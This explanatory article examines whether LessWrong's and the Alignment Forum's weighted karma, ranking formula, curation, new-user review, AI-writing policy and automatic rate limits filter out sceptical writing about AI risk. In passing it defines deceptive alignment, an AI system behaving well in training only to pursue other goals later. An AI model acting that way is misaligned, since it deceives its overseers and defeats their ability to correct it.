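# Karma, moderation and membership as filters on dissent on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

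## What are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and what counts as dissent there?

LessWrong is a public web forum about how to reason well, and it hosts much of the argument over whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The AI Alignment Forum, run by the same team, is a smaller site for researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make powerful AI systems act as people intend. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the net weighted score, called karma, helps determine what other readers see. Moderators and established members decide much of the rest. Some people who doubt the gloomier forecasts about AI say that these arrangements hide their writing.

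Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, after three years of writing about bias and belief on a group blog called Overcoming Bias. According to its FAQ, LessWrong exists to help people hold true beliefs and reach their goals, and it accepts posts on almost any subject. AI is a major topic there mainly because of Yudkowsky, who also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety and originally owned LessWrong.

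Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fiction, and Scott Alexander, another of LessWrong's main early writers, moved most of his essays to his own blog. By 2015 activity on the site had shrunk to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In 2017 Oliver Habryka assembled a full-time team to revive LessWrong, which reopened late that year on new code. The team reorganised in 2021 as Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit funded largely by donations.

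Lightcone Infrastructure has strong views about AI. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, it described much of its year's work as helping more people realise that AI will be a big deal, probably soon. It had built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and helped market MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the site of Lightcone Commons, its platform for donors, it also says it spent much of the last decade building "opinionatedly neutral" infrastructure, where people can share ideas despite strong disagreement. Both descriptions can be true, since an organisation with strong views can still run a fair forum, but its good intentions are weak evidence of how any particular post is treated.

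The Alignment Forum came later, opening in beta on 10 July 2018 and launching officially on 29 October 2018 (EA Forum, 2020). According to LessWrong's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". The new site replaced a narrower one that MIRI had built for its own style of research. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) presented the design as a compromise that gives specialists a place to talk to each other at a high level while still giving newcomers a way to join in and prove themselves.

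The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* explains that the two sites share one codebase, one database and one set of user accounts. Everything posted on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong. A LessWrong post or comment is copied to the Alignment Forum only if an Alignment Forum member or an administrator promotes it.

Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can read a non-member's criticism in the comments. Readers of the same post on the Alignment Forum don't see that comment until a member or administrator promotes it. The two sites also display scores differently. LessWrong shows overall karma next to a second score that counts only votes from people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum, while the Alignment Forum shows only the second score. Few people have those voting rights. LessWrong's launch FAQ put the forum's membership at 50 to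 100 in 2018 and said it would grow slowly, and the forum's August 2021 FAQ gave the same range.

### Why visibility there matters

Lightcone counted about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views on LessWrong in 2025. For a critic of AI pessimism, the number of readers probably matters less than who they are. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, described LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of AI safety research agendas, and reported seeing more and more links to them in mainstream news.

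Rose's team also surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, with about 200 respondents in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. In 2023 it asked them which four influences had mattered most to them. Around 40 named LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's writing there, compared with 125 who named the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Rose pointed out that the respondents to such a survey are people on whom the influences had worked. The results therefore provide little information about people LessWrong put off, such as sceptics who left in annoyance and would not have been invited to take part.

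Employers recruit there too. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), which advertised several jobs on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, was also posted on the Alignment Forum. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that neither site made it easy to cite its content in papers, although MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, did. This conflicts with the Alignment Forum's aim of becoming the archive and library of its field. If it does become that, critiques that never reach the forum will be missing from the first place later researchers look.

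### Four kinds of dissent

People who say that LessWrong punishes dissent can mean quite different things by the word.

Scepticism about AI catastrophe is the obvious case. A sceptic argues that the case for catastrophe is weak, or that its probability is low. One example is a 2023 post by a user called DavidW, "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default". (Deceptive alignment means that an AI system behaves well during training only in order to pursue other goals later.)

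People who all take the risk seriously also disagree with each other. Habryka wrote in December 2025 that the timelines in *AI 2027* are too short, although his team had built its website and he thinks the scenario probably did the world good.

Other dissenters criticise prominent people or the community. Mikhail Samin advised against donating to Lightcone, partly because of how Habryka runs it. Lightcone reprinted the advice in its fundraising appeal.

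Some people also object to the sites' own rules. When the Alignment Forum opened for testing in 2018, one reader hated its "even more explicit status stratification", because only people the moderators had approved would get the new marks and votes.

LessWrong's published rules treat these kinds of dissent differently, so it matters which one a complaint is about. Moderators sort posts into Frontpage posts, which every visitor sees by default, and Personal blogposts, which visitors can find by ticking a box on the homepage or looking in places such as the archive and the author's profile. Discussions of the community and posts about LessWrong itself are classed as Personal blogposts. A post about Lightcone's management or the karma system therefore starts with fewer readers, however good it is and whether it criticises or defends them. Arguments about AI risk face no such rule, but to reach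 the front page they must meet the general requirements that a post be relevant to the site's interests, have some independence from the week's news, and try to explain rather than persuade. A polemic could fail the last requirement whether its author is sceptical or pessimistic about AI risk. If someone groups all "critical posts" together and finds them badly placed, the result may only reflect these sorting rules.

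The line between scepticism about AI risk and disagreement among people who worry about it is blurry. Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team mentioned above, which aims to reduce existential risks from AI. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah said that he expects researchers to see problems coming, and he explained where he thinks the "doomers" go wrong. He criticises pessimism but does not dismiss the danger. A forum that welcomes people like Shah may still not give a fair hearing to someone who thinks the whole worry is a mistake.

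### Stance bias and filtering by quality

Stance bias is a difference in votes or treatment between texts of equal quality that comes from the positions they take. Both sites also filter openly by quality, which is not stance bias. They could hardly avoid doing so, since new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, by Lightcone's account, and much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated writing. The Alignment Forum filters more strictly. According to a note on its FAQ page, researchers should be able to trust that they will want to read whatever they find there, "even at the expense of some false negatives", meaning good texts that the filter keeps out. These false negatives amount to stance bias only if good sceptical posts are kept out more often than equally good pessimistic ones.

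Two hypothetical posts on deceptive alignment are each 4,000 words long, state their premises, answer the best objection and correct an error that a commenter found. The one that concludes deception is likely settles at 150 karma points, and the one that concludes it is unlikely settles at 60. If the posts differ in no other way, the 90-point gap is stance bias.

Real posts nearly always differ in some other way too. A post tends to get more readers if its author is well known and fewer if it appears on a busy day. LessWrong's page *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism* collects posts that argue against the core case for AI catastrophe. On 13 December 2025 it listed 27, with scores from 5 to 369. Two were by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who published them less than two weeks apart in May 2023. "The bullseye framework: My case against AI doom" had 89 points, and the other, on why AI systems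 will not become fanatical maximisers, had 5. That 84-point gap, between two posts by one author on the same side of the argument, is almost as wide as the gap in the invented example. A single sceptical post that scores far below a single pessimistic one therefore proves very little, and it would take a pattern across many well-matched pairs to show much.

"Equal quality" is harder to define. LessWrong asks users to vote up what they want to see more of and vote down what they want to see less of. A reader who is confident that a conclusion is false has a legitimate reason to suspect a mistake in the argument even before finding it, just as most people would distrust a proof that 1 equals 2. Such a reader votes the post down and sincerely regards the vote as a judgement of quality, but the author will call it bias. The author is right if the argument was as good as its rival. But to establish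 that, somebody has to judge the argument without relying on the conclusion, and most people who know the subject well enough to judge already have a view.

The bias could also favor dissent. LessWrong's FAQ advertises a willingness to doubt conventional wisdom, and readers who are proud of that willingness may rate a competent dissenter more highly for dissenting.

### Where a critical text can be stopped

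Between a critic's first idea and a wide readership there are six places where the text can stop.

1. The author never writes it, perhaps because they expect a hostile or merely exhausting reception.
2. A moderator rejects it. This happens to new users, whose first posts and comments the moderators review. Rejected texts go to a separate public section of the site.
3. Readers vote it down. The homepage list weighs karma against age, so a post with a low score sinks sooner. Heavy downvoting also triggers automatic limits on how often its author may post.
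4. A moderator leaves it off the front page and files it as a Personal blogpost.
5. The moderators do not curate it. Curation is their choice of about three posts a week for a star, a place on the homepage and an email to subscribers, of whom there were over 30,000 in January 2025. They choose only from Frontpage posts.
6. Nobody promotes it to the Alignment Forum.

Authors with enough karma can also delete comments under their own posts, including critical ones, and ban people from commenting there.

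A rejected text does not appear in the ordinary listings, whereas an uncurated post still does and misses only a bonus that few posts get. LessWrong published 748 posts in November 2025, an unusually busy month because participants in a residency had to publish daily. At three a week, the moderators would have curated about 13 of them, or fewer than one in fifty. Since most posts are not curated, leaving out a sceptic's post suggests bias only if curated posts lean to one side more than the pool of good candidates does.

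Promotion to the Alignment Forum is harder to interpret, because the forum selects by topic as well as quality. Before the launch, the team asked 34 early users to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they wanted to see various kinds of content. New theoretical alignment research scored 4.4. Informal discussion of "very core background questions" about advanced AI scored 3.3, which on that scale means a post every month or two. An essay about whether there is an alignment problem at all probably belongs in the less popular category, so a member with no objection to its conclusion might still not promote it.

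The six points also differ in how much public evidence they leave. Anyone can look up a post's score, its front-page status, its curation star and its Alignment Forum symbol, and the rejected texts are public too. But there is no record of the essays that discouraged critics decided not to write. A study of karma covers only posts that somebody wrote and the moderators let through, so if the main effect of a hostile audience is to make sceptics stop writing, the scores of the remaining posts could still look fair.

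## How do votes and curation decide which posts get read?

Readers vote on a LessWrong post by clicking for an ordinary vote or holding the button down (double-tapping on a phone) for a strong one. LessWrong asks them to judge each post separately and not to vote down everything a particular user has written. A vote adds or removes more points when the voter has more karma, which is the sum of the scores on all their posts and comments.

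The vote weights below come from *Vote Strength*, a page by the contributor jimrandomh on the site's wiki, last edited in April 2024. The last column shows the result when ten newcomers each give a post an ordinary upvote and two users with the karma shown each give it a strong downvote.

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote | Ten newcomers' upvotes minus two strong downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
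| 0 | 1 | 1 | +8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | +6 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | +4 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 | +2 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 | −4 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 | −8 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 | −10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 | −12 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 | −14 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 | −16 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 | −18 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 | −20 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 | −22 |

If ten people each give a post one point and two users with 10,000 karma strongly downvote it, those two remove 18 points and the post ends up at −8. Two users with 500 karma each would be enough to cancel all ten upvotes. The weights can also protect an unpopular post. If ten newcomers each took one point from a sceptical essay and two 10,000-karma users strongly upvoted it, its score would be +8.

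Nearly all of this inequality comes from strong votes, because an ordinary vote is never worth more than 2 points. If the two 10,000-karma users had cast ordinary downvotes, they would have removed 4 points and left the post at 6. The inequality therefore depends heavily on how freely people use strong votes, which the site leaves largely to their good faith. In the discussion under LessWrong's *Vote Strength* page, one user admitted to strong-upvoting more often lately and called it a bad habit.

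### From karma to a place on the front page

A post normally appears in Latest Posts, the main list on the homepage, once moderators class it as a Frontpage post, which they do only if its author allows it. In addition to its other criteria for these posts, LessWrong generally keeps "divisive topics" off the front page, but it doesn't define the term. A moderator could apply it to an attack on AI pessimism, but people argue about AI on the site every day, so it probably refers to subjects such as party politics.

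To rank the posts in the list, LessWrong says it uses the same formula as Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. The programmer amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, gives a simple version:

score = (P − 1) / (T + 2)^1.8

P is the number of points and T is the age in hours. Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. Because age is raised to a power, every post eventually sinks, however popular, and a larger exponent makes it sink faster. The exponent of 1.8 is Hacker News's and LessWrong may use another, so the numbers that follow illustrate the mechanism, not actual positions on LessWrong.

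Suppose the post in the example is six hours old and got its ten points from newcomers. Its ranking score is 10 divided by 8^1.8, or about 0.24. If all votes counted equally, the two downvotes would lower the score to 0.19, about what a ten-point post would score an hour later anyway. With two strong downvotes worth 9 points each, the score becomes −0.19. The formula places the post below every post with even one net point from someone other than its author, including posts that are weeks old. A negative score moves towards zero as the post ages but never rises above it. Nine more newcomers would have to upvote the post to make its score positive again, and few people will now come across it.

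The same two downvotes barely lower a popular post's rank. If other readers have given a post 100 points after six hours, losing 18 of them lowers its rank about as much as one more hour of age would. A critical post is therefore most vulnerable to downvotes in its first hours, before it has gained many points.

Winning the votes back later only partly fixes the problem. To keep its score of 0.24 for another 24 hours, the ten-point post would need 121 points. With a lower exponent of 1.2, it would still need 53 to keep its score. If readers misjudge a post on its first day and change their minds on the third, most of the people who would have seen it have already moved on.

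Hacker News also adjusts its rankings in ways that could hurt dissenters. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), the site multiplied scores by various penalties, including a severe one for "controversial" stories with more than 40 comments. LessWrong's developers mention only karma, age and tags when they describe their own list in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. By that description, a critique that starts a long argument doesn't lose rank for it.

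By default, LessWrong's ranking gives extra karma to posts tagged as being about rationality or "world modeling" (how things in the world work). The developers made this change when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else. Users can set their own boosts and penalties for tags. The default puts AI posts at a disadvantage whether they are gloomy or sceptical, so it isn't evidence of bias against either view.

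Karma influences readers even when a post is still visible. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* points out that people looking at a list of posts can judge each one only by its title, karma and author unless they open it or hover over it. The author's name may matter a good deal. DirectedEvolution (2026), in *Rats just wanna have fun*, analysed the site's posts with an AI coding tool and found that who wrote a post explained more of the variation in karma than surface features of its language and topic did. This doesn't prove that readers vote based on the author's name, because good writers tend to write good posts.

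### Recommendations and the feed

LessWrong's main list used to consist only of Latest Posts. The site then changed the default for logged-in users to a mixture, with half the posts coming from the karma-and-age ranking and half from a commercial recommendation engine that draws on each user's history. The developers require half of the engine's suggestions to be more than a year old and another 30% to be between 30 days and a year old. This gives a good critique that dropped out of view in its first week a second chance to be read, which the older system rarely offered.

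The recommendation engine learns from whether people click on a post, whether they scroll as far as the comments, and how they vote. In an early test, users who saw its recommendations clicked 20–30% more often than a comparison group, but the developers then found that it had done this by showing people the most clickbait-like posts. They limited the age of recommended posts and rotated them more, accepting that people would click less. The engine could still promote a provocative sceptical post that many people open and then vote down, although the developers say it does distinguish upvotes from downvotes. They also admit that they have little insight into how it selects posts, so an author whose post is never recommended can't find out why.

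LessWrong has since added a feed that mixes posts, comments and short notes in one scrolling column. It began as an optional test and later replaced Recent Discussion, a homepage section that showed the newest comment activity on all posts, including Personal blogposts, regardless of score. The change probably made low-scoring posts with active comment sections somewhat less visible. Several users objected, and one said they had liked the old section because it was varied and no algorithm steered their attention. Users can raise the share of recent comments in the feed with sliders, but the developers say very few users ever adjust settings.

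### Comments and agreement votes

Much of the criticism on LessWrong appears in comments, which have their own rankings. LessWrong collapses heavily downvoted comments, so readers have to click to read them, although users can change this in their account settings. In a comment on the FAQ, one reader complained that when comments are sorted by score, early ones collect votes because they are at the top, and those votes keep them there. This particularly hurts careful rebuttals, since a critic who spends three days checking an argument posts after most readers have left.

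The EA Forum uses LessWrong's voting code. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on that forum, argues that one or two strong votes stand out more on comments than on posts to someone skimming, because comments attract less interest. A strong downvote from one user with 10,000 karma takes a comment from 5 points to −4.

In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote on comments, which records whether the reader agrees and doesn't affect the karma of the comment or its author. Users had been asking for something like it for years, because people kept downvoting comments they disagreed with, and visitors with other opinions then found pages of highly rated comments that all took one side. With two votes, a reader can upvote a well-made argument and also record disagreement with its conclusion. A sceptic's comment might have +20 karma and −15 agreement and still appear near the top of the thread.

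Users were divided when separate agreement voting was introduced. Some were relieved that they could vote on karma and agreement separately. One thought agreement should affect ranking, since a true comment is more worth reading than a false one. Another expected the two scores to match in most cases and differ only in unusual ones, such as excellent statements of unpopular views. Those cases matter most to dissenters, so the feature could be valuable to them even if it rarely changed anything else. But a frequent commenter said that seeing a comment at +8 for karma and −9 for agreement felt worse than seeing plain downvotes, and made them want to stop commenting. Another worry was that people who could click "disagree" would stop explaining why.

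Posts had no agreement vote when moderators discussed the matter in 2023, and they still appear to have none. LessWrong's FAQ describes the feature only for comments, and DirectedEvolution's post of 23 November 2026 showed a single score. A reader who thinks a sceptical post is well argued but wrong therefore has only one vote to express both opinions, so stance bias is probably a bigger danger for posts than for comments. The reader can still leave a critical comment, but that takes far longer than voting.

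### Which posts moderators curate

LessWrong's core team and a few other moderators choose which posts to curate, and the site isn't recruiting more moderators. They look for posts they consider "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". They almost never choose organisational announcements or news that will be unimportant in a few years. The stated criteria include nothing for or against sceptical content and no requirement to balance opinions about AI.

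The word "important" is open to interpretation. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe will find a new argument for expecting it sooner important. They should find a strong argument that it won't happen at least as important, because so much would change if it were right. Determining whether moderators apply the word evenly requires looking at the posts they choose, not just the criteria.

Curation makes a post much more visible. The homepage shows the three most recently curated posts, so at three curations a week each post stays there for about a week, long after the ranking formula would have moved it down the page. Typically more than half of the mailing list's 30,000-odd subscribers open the email, so at least 15,000 people see that the post exists. Karma plays no formal part in curation, and moderators can curate a post that voters have neglected.

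Votes and curation also determine which posts reach audio listeners. One LessWrong podcast carries readings of curated and popular posts, and another carries posts with 30 karma or more. The post in the example would appear on neither podcast, whether it had −8 karma or +10.

### A second vote, a year later

The Annual Review gives posts another chance to be read. Each December, LessWrong asks users to decide which posts from the previous calendar year have held up, a process it compares to peer review. Users nominate posts by voting on them, then write reviews, and a final vote ranks the posts. The 2024 Review began in December 2025, almost two years after posts from January 2024 were published, so readers could compare their claims with what had happened since.

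Each voter has a budget of points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of it. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* lists 1 point for a vote of strength 1, 10 for strength 4 and 45 for strength 9. These figures fit the quadratic function n(n + 1)/2, where n is the strength, although one commenter objected that the "quadratic" system doesn't follow a quadratic function. Each extra unit of strength takes one more point than the last. Because one vote of strength 9 uses as many points as 45 votes of strength 1, the system discourages people from spending everything on a favourite or on sinking a post they hate.

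A vote of a given strength uses the same number of points for every voter, but it counts for more when the voter has more strong-vote power. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, LessWrong multiplies each vote by that power, so a vote of strength 9 counts for 81 if the voter has 10,000 karma and for 27 if the voter has 100. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?*, the post that announced the 2024 Review, suspected that very active users have a further advantage, because only they have read enough posts to use all their points sensibly.

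Users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024 and reviewed 196, or about 4%. The final vote had 363 voters, 135 of whom cast at least six votes. A small group of committed users, who probably already read the site closely, can therefore shape the result.

The Review's delay gives readers a chance to correct a hasty first judgement of a sceptical post. But someone has to remember the post and nominate it, and few people can do that if it dropped off the homepage in an afternoon. The 2023 Review also let people nominate writing from elsewhere on the internet that had contributed to the discussion on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so work by critics who had never posted on either site could be included if a user nominated it.

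The organisers of the first Review hid authors' names and put the posts in random order. They later dropped much of this to help people navigate the candidates, and because readers see who wrote a post once they open it. If well-known authors get extra votes because of their names when their posts first appear, they can therefore get them again in the Review.

### Should established users' votes count for more?

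*Revisiting the karma system* argues against weighted votes because of who has the most karma. Those users tend to be the most active, and the most active are probably the most committed to the movement. Committed members of any group are more likely to share its usual beliefs, so posts expressing those beliefs would do well even if all votes were equal, and the weights add to the advantage. After fewer than a dozen posts, the writer had a strong vote worth 5 points and thought this was far too much.

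On LessWrong the effect can also reinforce itself. If two users with 10,000 karma strongly upvote a newcomer's first post, the newcomer gains 18 karma and a strong vote worth 2 points instead of 1. Established users therefore help decide who else gains voting power. This effect weakens as users accumulate karma, because vote weight grows much more slowly than karma does. A user with 10,000 karma has only three times the strong vote of a user with 100. A commenter on another EA Forum post, *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, objected that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders, but that ratio requires half a million karma, and another commenter noted that nobody on the EA Forum had even 25,000.

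LessWrong's defence is that people who have earned the community's respect and trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. A supporter of the same system on the EA Forum added that karma, though imperfect, tracks how useful a writer has been, and that useful writers tend to be good judges of posts. This is plausible for many kinds of quality. For example, someone who has written a hundred well-received posts can probably spot a muddled argument faster than a new member can.

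Karma isn't specific to a subject, however. A user who earned 5,000 points with funny stories and advice on sleep casts a strong vote of 8 points on a technical paper about deceptive alignment, while a machine-learning professor with a new account casts a vote of 1. The users who awarded the karma may also share a mistake. If most of them overrate or underrate the danger from AI, they'll tend to reward writers who do the same, and those writers' growing voting power will look like growing expertise.

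Weighted votes also make cheating harder. If all votes were equal, one person with ten fake accounts could outvote nine honest readers. Under LessWrong's weights, one strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma cancels all ten. The site also forbids voting with fake accounts, and moderators can take away a user's right to vote and reverse past votes. The danger of fake accounts is a good reason to give new accounts little power, but a much weaker reason to give a user with 10,000 karma almost twice the strong vote of a user with 500, who has already shown that they are a real person.

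A commenter on *Vote Strength* recalled that the vote weights were also partly meant to keep waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. The weights would do this whether the new users were right or wrong, so they could slow the spread of either scepticism or fear about AI catastrophe, depending on which is more common among newcomers than among regulars. To find out which is happening, someone would have to compare how high-karma and low-karma users vote on the same sceptical posts. LessWrong has that information but keeps individual votes private, and its moderators say they look at voting patterns quite rarely, usually with only one of them seeing the data.

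## How do moderators decide who may post, and how often?

A moderator must approve a newcomer's first post or comment before readers can vote on it. According to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators review every first submission and watch the next few before giving the user full approval. The software later flags users for another review if their karma turns negative or if readers vote down several of their submissions in a row.

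Moderators look for a first submission that applies the site's basic ideas about reasoning, such as treating beliefs as probabilities. They also want it to open clearly, address LessWrong's readers and take account of what those readers have already said about the topic. Strength in one of these qualities can make up for weakness in another. Moderators hold posts about AI to a higher standard because so many newcomers want to write about it.

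The guide tells newcomers that they may question positions commonly held on LessWrong, but that it is more productive to respond to the existing arguments. This probably demands more work from a sceptic about AI risk, who has to find and answer more than 15 years of arguments, than from someone who agrees with most regulars and mainly has to find something new to say. Still, the requirement has an obvious justification, because regulars had already spent hundreds of hours on objections such as "we can just unplug it", as one user pointed out when the moderators discussed the rules with users in 2023. Moderators also complained about naive posts from people who accept the danger. One common proposal was to build an AI that does nothing, which wouldn't prevent others from building an AI that acts.

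The moderator Raemon reported in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) that the team spent about 20 minutes a day reviewing about 20 posts and comments from newer users. That is roughly a minute each, enough to read perhaps 250 words. The moderators' judgment of a 4,000-word essay therefore depends heavily on its first paragraphs, and they may never read the whole essay if a critic builds up slowly to an unusual conclusion.

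### Rejected texts

Until spring 2023, moderators who received a poor first submission could approve it and let readers vote it down, or block it without anyone else knowing. They then created a public page for rejected posts and comments, usually with a reason attached and without the author's username. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that this lets readers find good submissions that moderators rejected by mistake, and check whether moderators are making systematic errors.

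An author who disagrees with a rejection can message the moderators, raise it in a monthly open thread or write a post about moderation. If the author is a newcomer, a moderator would also have to approve that post.

Moderators choose from a set of standard reasons for rejection and often add their own comments. The standard reasons include low-quality or introductory AI content, muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction and gratuitous offensiveness. None of them prohibits a particular conclusion. However, "not addressing relevant prior discussion" also covers posts that argue against a position without making clear who holds it, a mistake only critics can make.

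Some rejections have nothing to do with the argument. For example, *Is intelligence a process rather than an entity* proposed that intelligence arises from connections between things, and that people should build general AI differently as a result. The moderators' stated reason was "LLM-generated content". (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system that writes text.)

In the first weeks of stricter review in 2023, moderators rejected about nine comments a day, while only two or three a day from newer users met their standard. One reader who browsed the new page found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky, someone who heard voices at night, and a lot of fiction and beginners' questions. The reader came away with more respect for the moderators. This suggests that many of the rejections were easy decisions, but it gives little evidence about the difficult ones,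 where a moderator's own opinion of AI risk could most affect the decision.

Review can also discourage people from submitting anything. The message newcomers see compares a first post to a university application, and one user said it would have made them delay posting too long or drop several ideas. Raemon shared the worry that the most conscientious writers would hesitate most, but saw no obvious fall in submissions after a week. The announcement of the rejection page argued instead that newcomers risk less from a moderator's quick feedback than from a crowd's downvotes.

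### AI-written text

LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI-written text in March 2025. Under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, established users could write with AI help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. The policy suggested spending at least one minute of work for every 50 words. Users also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, although they could put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers click to open. First-time writers may not submit any AI text. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, on the website of the essayist Gwern, similarly suggested that LessWrong require a human to improve AI text before posting it, unless the point is to show what an AI wrote.

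The moderators replaced most of this policy in March 2026. They admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that they had enforced the old one "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". The new policy defines "LLM output" as any of the following:

- text that an LLM wrote entirely
- text that a human wrote and an LLM then substantially edited
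- text that an LLM wrote and a human then edited

LessWrong requires authors to put text written by an LLM in a marked block that names the model. The rule doesn't cover light editing by an LLM, code, or a person's own account of facts and arguments found with an LLM's help. The site's software estimates how likely each post is to contain AI text and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. This check now applies to approved users too, and the moderators said they were lowering the threshold.

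The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as its author's testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author shouldn't have to answer that an AI wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident.

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, objected that the new definition covered several of his own widely read posts. He dictates a draft, has an AI turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. Moderators replied that his posts were fine and that their detector gave all of them a score of 0.0. They also offered to check heavily edited posts before publication if authors asked. An unknown writer who works the same way could ask too, but would have no popular posts to point to. But moderators said that many high-karma users, too, misjudge how much of the thinking in their AI-edited text is still their own.

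The policy applies equally to sceptics and pessimists. It may still affect outsiders more, especially those who don't write English fluently. The moderators advise them to write in their own language and have an AI translate it word for word, without improving anything. But comments that an AI has improved may get more votes. One user reported that a comment written with the help of Anthropic's AI, Claude, got 13 upvotes, while one written without help in the same discussion got 1.

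### How the automatic rate limits work

Once a newcomer's texts are live, votes start to determine how often they may post. The software uses the user's total karma and three other numbers:

- **Recent karma:** the net votes on the user's last 20 posts and comments, without the user's own upvotes.
- **Last month's karma:** the part of recent karma that comes from items published in the past 30 days.
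- **Distinct downvoters:** how many different people have voted the user's recent writing down.

The table gives the rules that Raemon listed as current on 25 January 2025. When several apply, the strictest one decides.

| Trigger | Distinct downvoters | Total karma | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total karma | No minimum | Below 5 | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma | No minimum | −1 or less | 1 comment a day, 1 post every 2 weeks |
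| Recent karma 1 or less | No minimum | Below 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 or less | 3 | Any | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or less | 4 | Any | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma −15 or less | 4 | 500 or less | 1 comment every 3 days |
| Last month's karma −30 or less | 5 | −1 or less | 1 comment a week |
| Recent karma −15 or less | 4 | Any | 1 post a week |
| Recent karma −30 or less | 5 | −1 or less | 1 post every 2 weeks |
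| Recent karma −45 or less | 5 | −1 or less | 1 post every 3 weeks |
| Recent karma −60 or less | 5 | −1 or less | 1 post every 4 weeks |
| Last post at −15 or less | 4 | Any | 1 post a week |
| Last post at −45 or less | 5 | Any | 1 post every 3 weeks |

Suppose a newcomer has written 20 comments and nothing else. Other readers have given 19 of them 2 points each, for a total of 38. The latest comment, a blunt attack on an argument for AI doom, stands at −40. The newcomer's total karma and recent karma are therefore both −2, which limits them to one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Four users with 25,000 karma each could bring the comment to −40 by themselves, because each of their strong downvotes removes 10 points. To earn the 38 points, the newcomer might have needed upvotes from 38 other newcomers.

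If the next comment also gets 2 points, total karma rises to zero and the limit eases to three comments a day. But recent karma stays at −2, because each new comment worth 2 points replaces an old one worth the same. If the newcomer keeps earning 2 points a comment, the three-a-day limit lasts until they have written 20 more comments and the one at −40 is no longer among the last 20, which would take about a week.

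Raemon says that most comments get no votes, so 19 upvoted comments in a row is a generous assumption. If only ten had received 2 points and the other nine none, both totals would be −20. With four downvoters, the newcomer could then comment only once every three days. Getting back to normal would take about three weeks, even if every new comment earned 2 points and the unvoted comments were the first to drop out.

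An established user has more protection, but it isn't clear how much. Suppose the author of the 20 comments in the first example also had 300 karma from older writing. Under the limits in the table, they could write at most one comment an hour and three a day. But Raemon added a note to the rules that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative total karma, and this user's total is 298. Several of the listed rules don't include that condition. About a year after the January 2025 update, one user reported a limit of three comments a day until their last 20 items had at least 2 karma, so that rule, at least, still seems to apply to people whose total karma isn't negative.

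### What changed after complaints

Users complained about the limits almost at once, and the moderators changed some of them. Two of the eight limits on commenting originally applied even under a user's own posts, which could prevent authors from answering objections to their arguments. After the blogger omnizoid complained, Raemon removed both restrictions, leaving only an eight-second wait between comments. The published list of rules still describes some limits as covering an author's own posts.

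The moderators also changed which downvoters count towards the minimum number required for some rate limits. The software originally included people who had downvoted a user's popular comments, but it now counts only those who downvoted comments with a negative net score. Suppose a user who comments often has recent karma of 3, and four people have each downvoted a different one of the user's popular comments. An opponent with 10,000 karma then strongly downvotes a comment that had 1 point. This removes 9 points, leaving the comment at −8 and the user's recent karma at −6. Under the original rule, the four earlier downvoters counted, so a single opponent could cut the user to one comment a day. Now only the opponent counts, so the user avoids that limit. The user is still limited to three comments a day, because that limit has no minimum number of downvoters.

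Other problems are harder to fix. One user pointed out that their last 20 comments went back months, so a rule meant to cool down heated exchanges was limiting someone who rarely posted. Another ironically advised people under a limit to write comments that nobody will vote on, because these push the unpopular ones out of the last 20. The same user advised against stating true facts that too few readers already know. Raemon accepted that voters sometimes misjudge technical comments, but said that the site also attracts people who write technical-sounding nonsense and drive serious researchers away.

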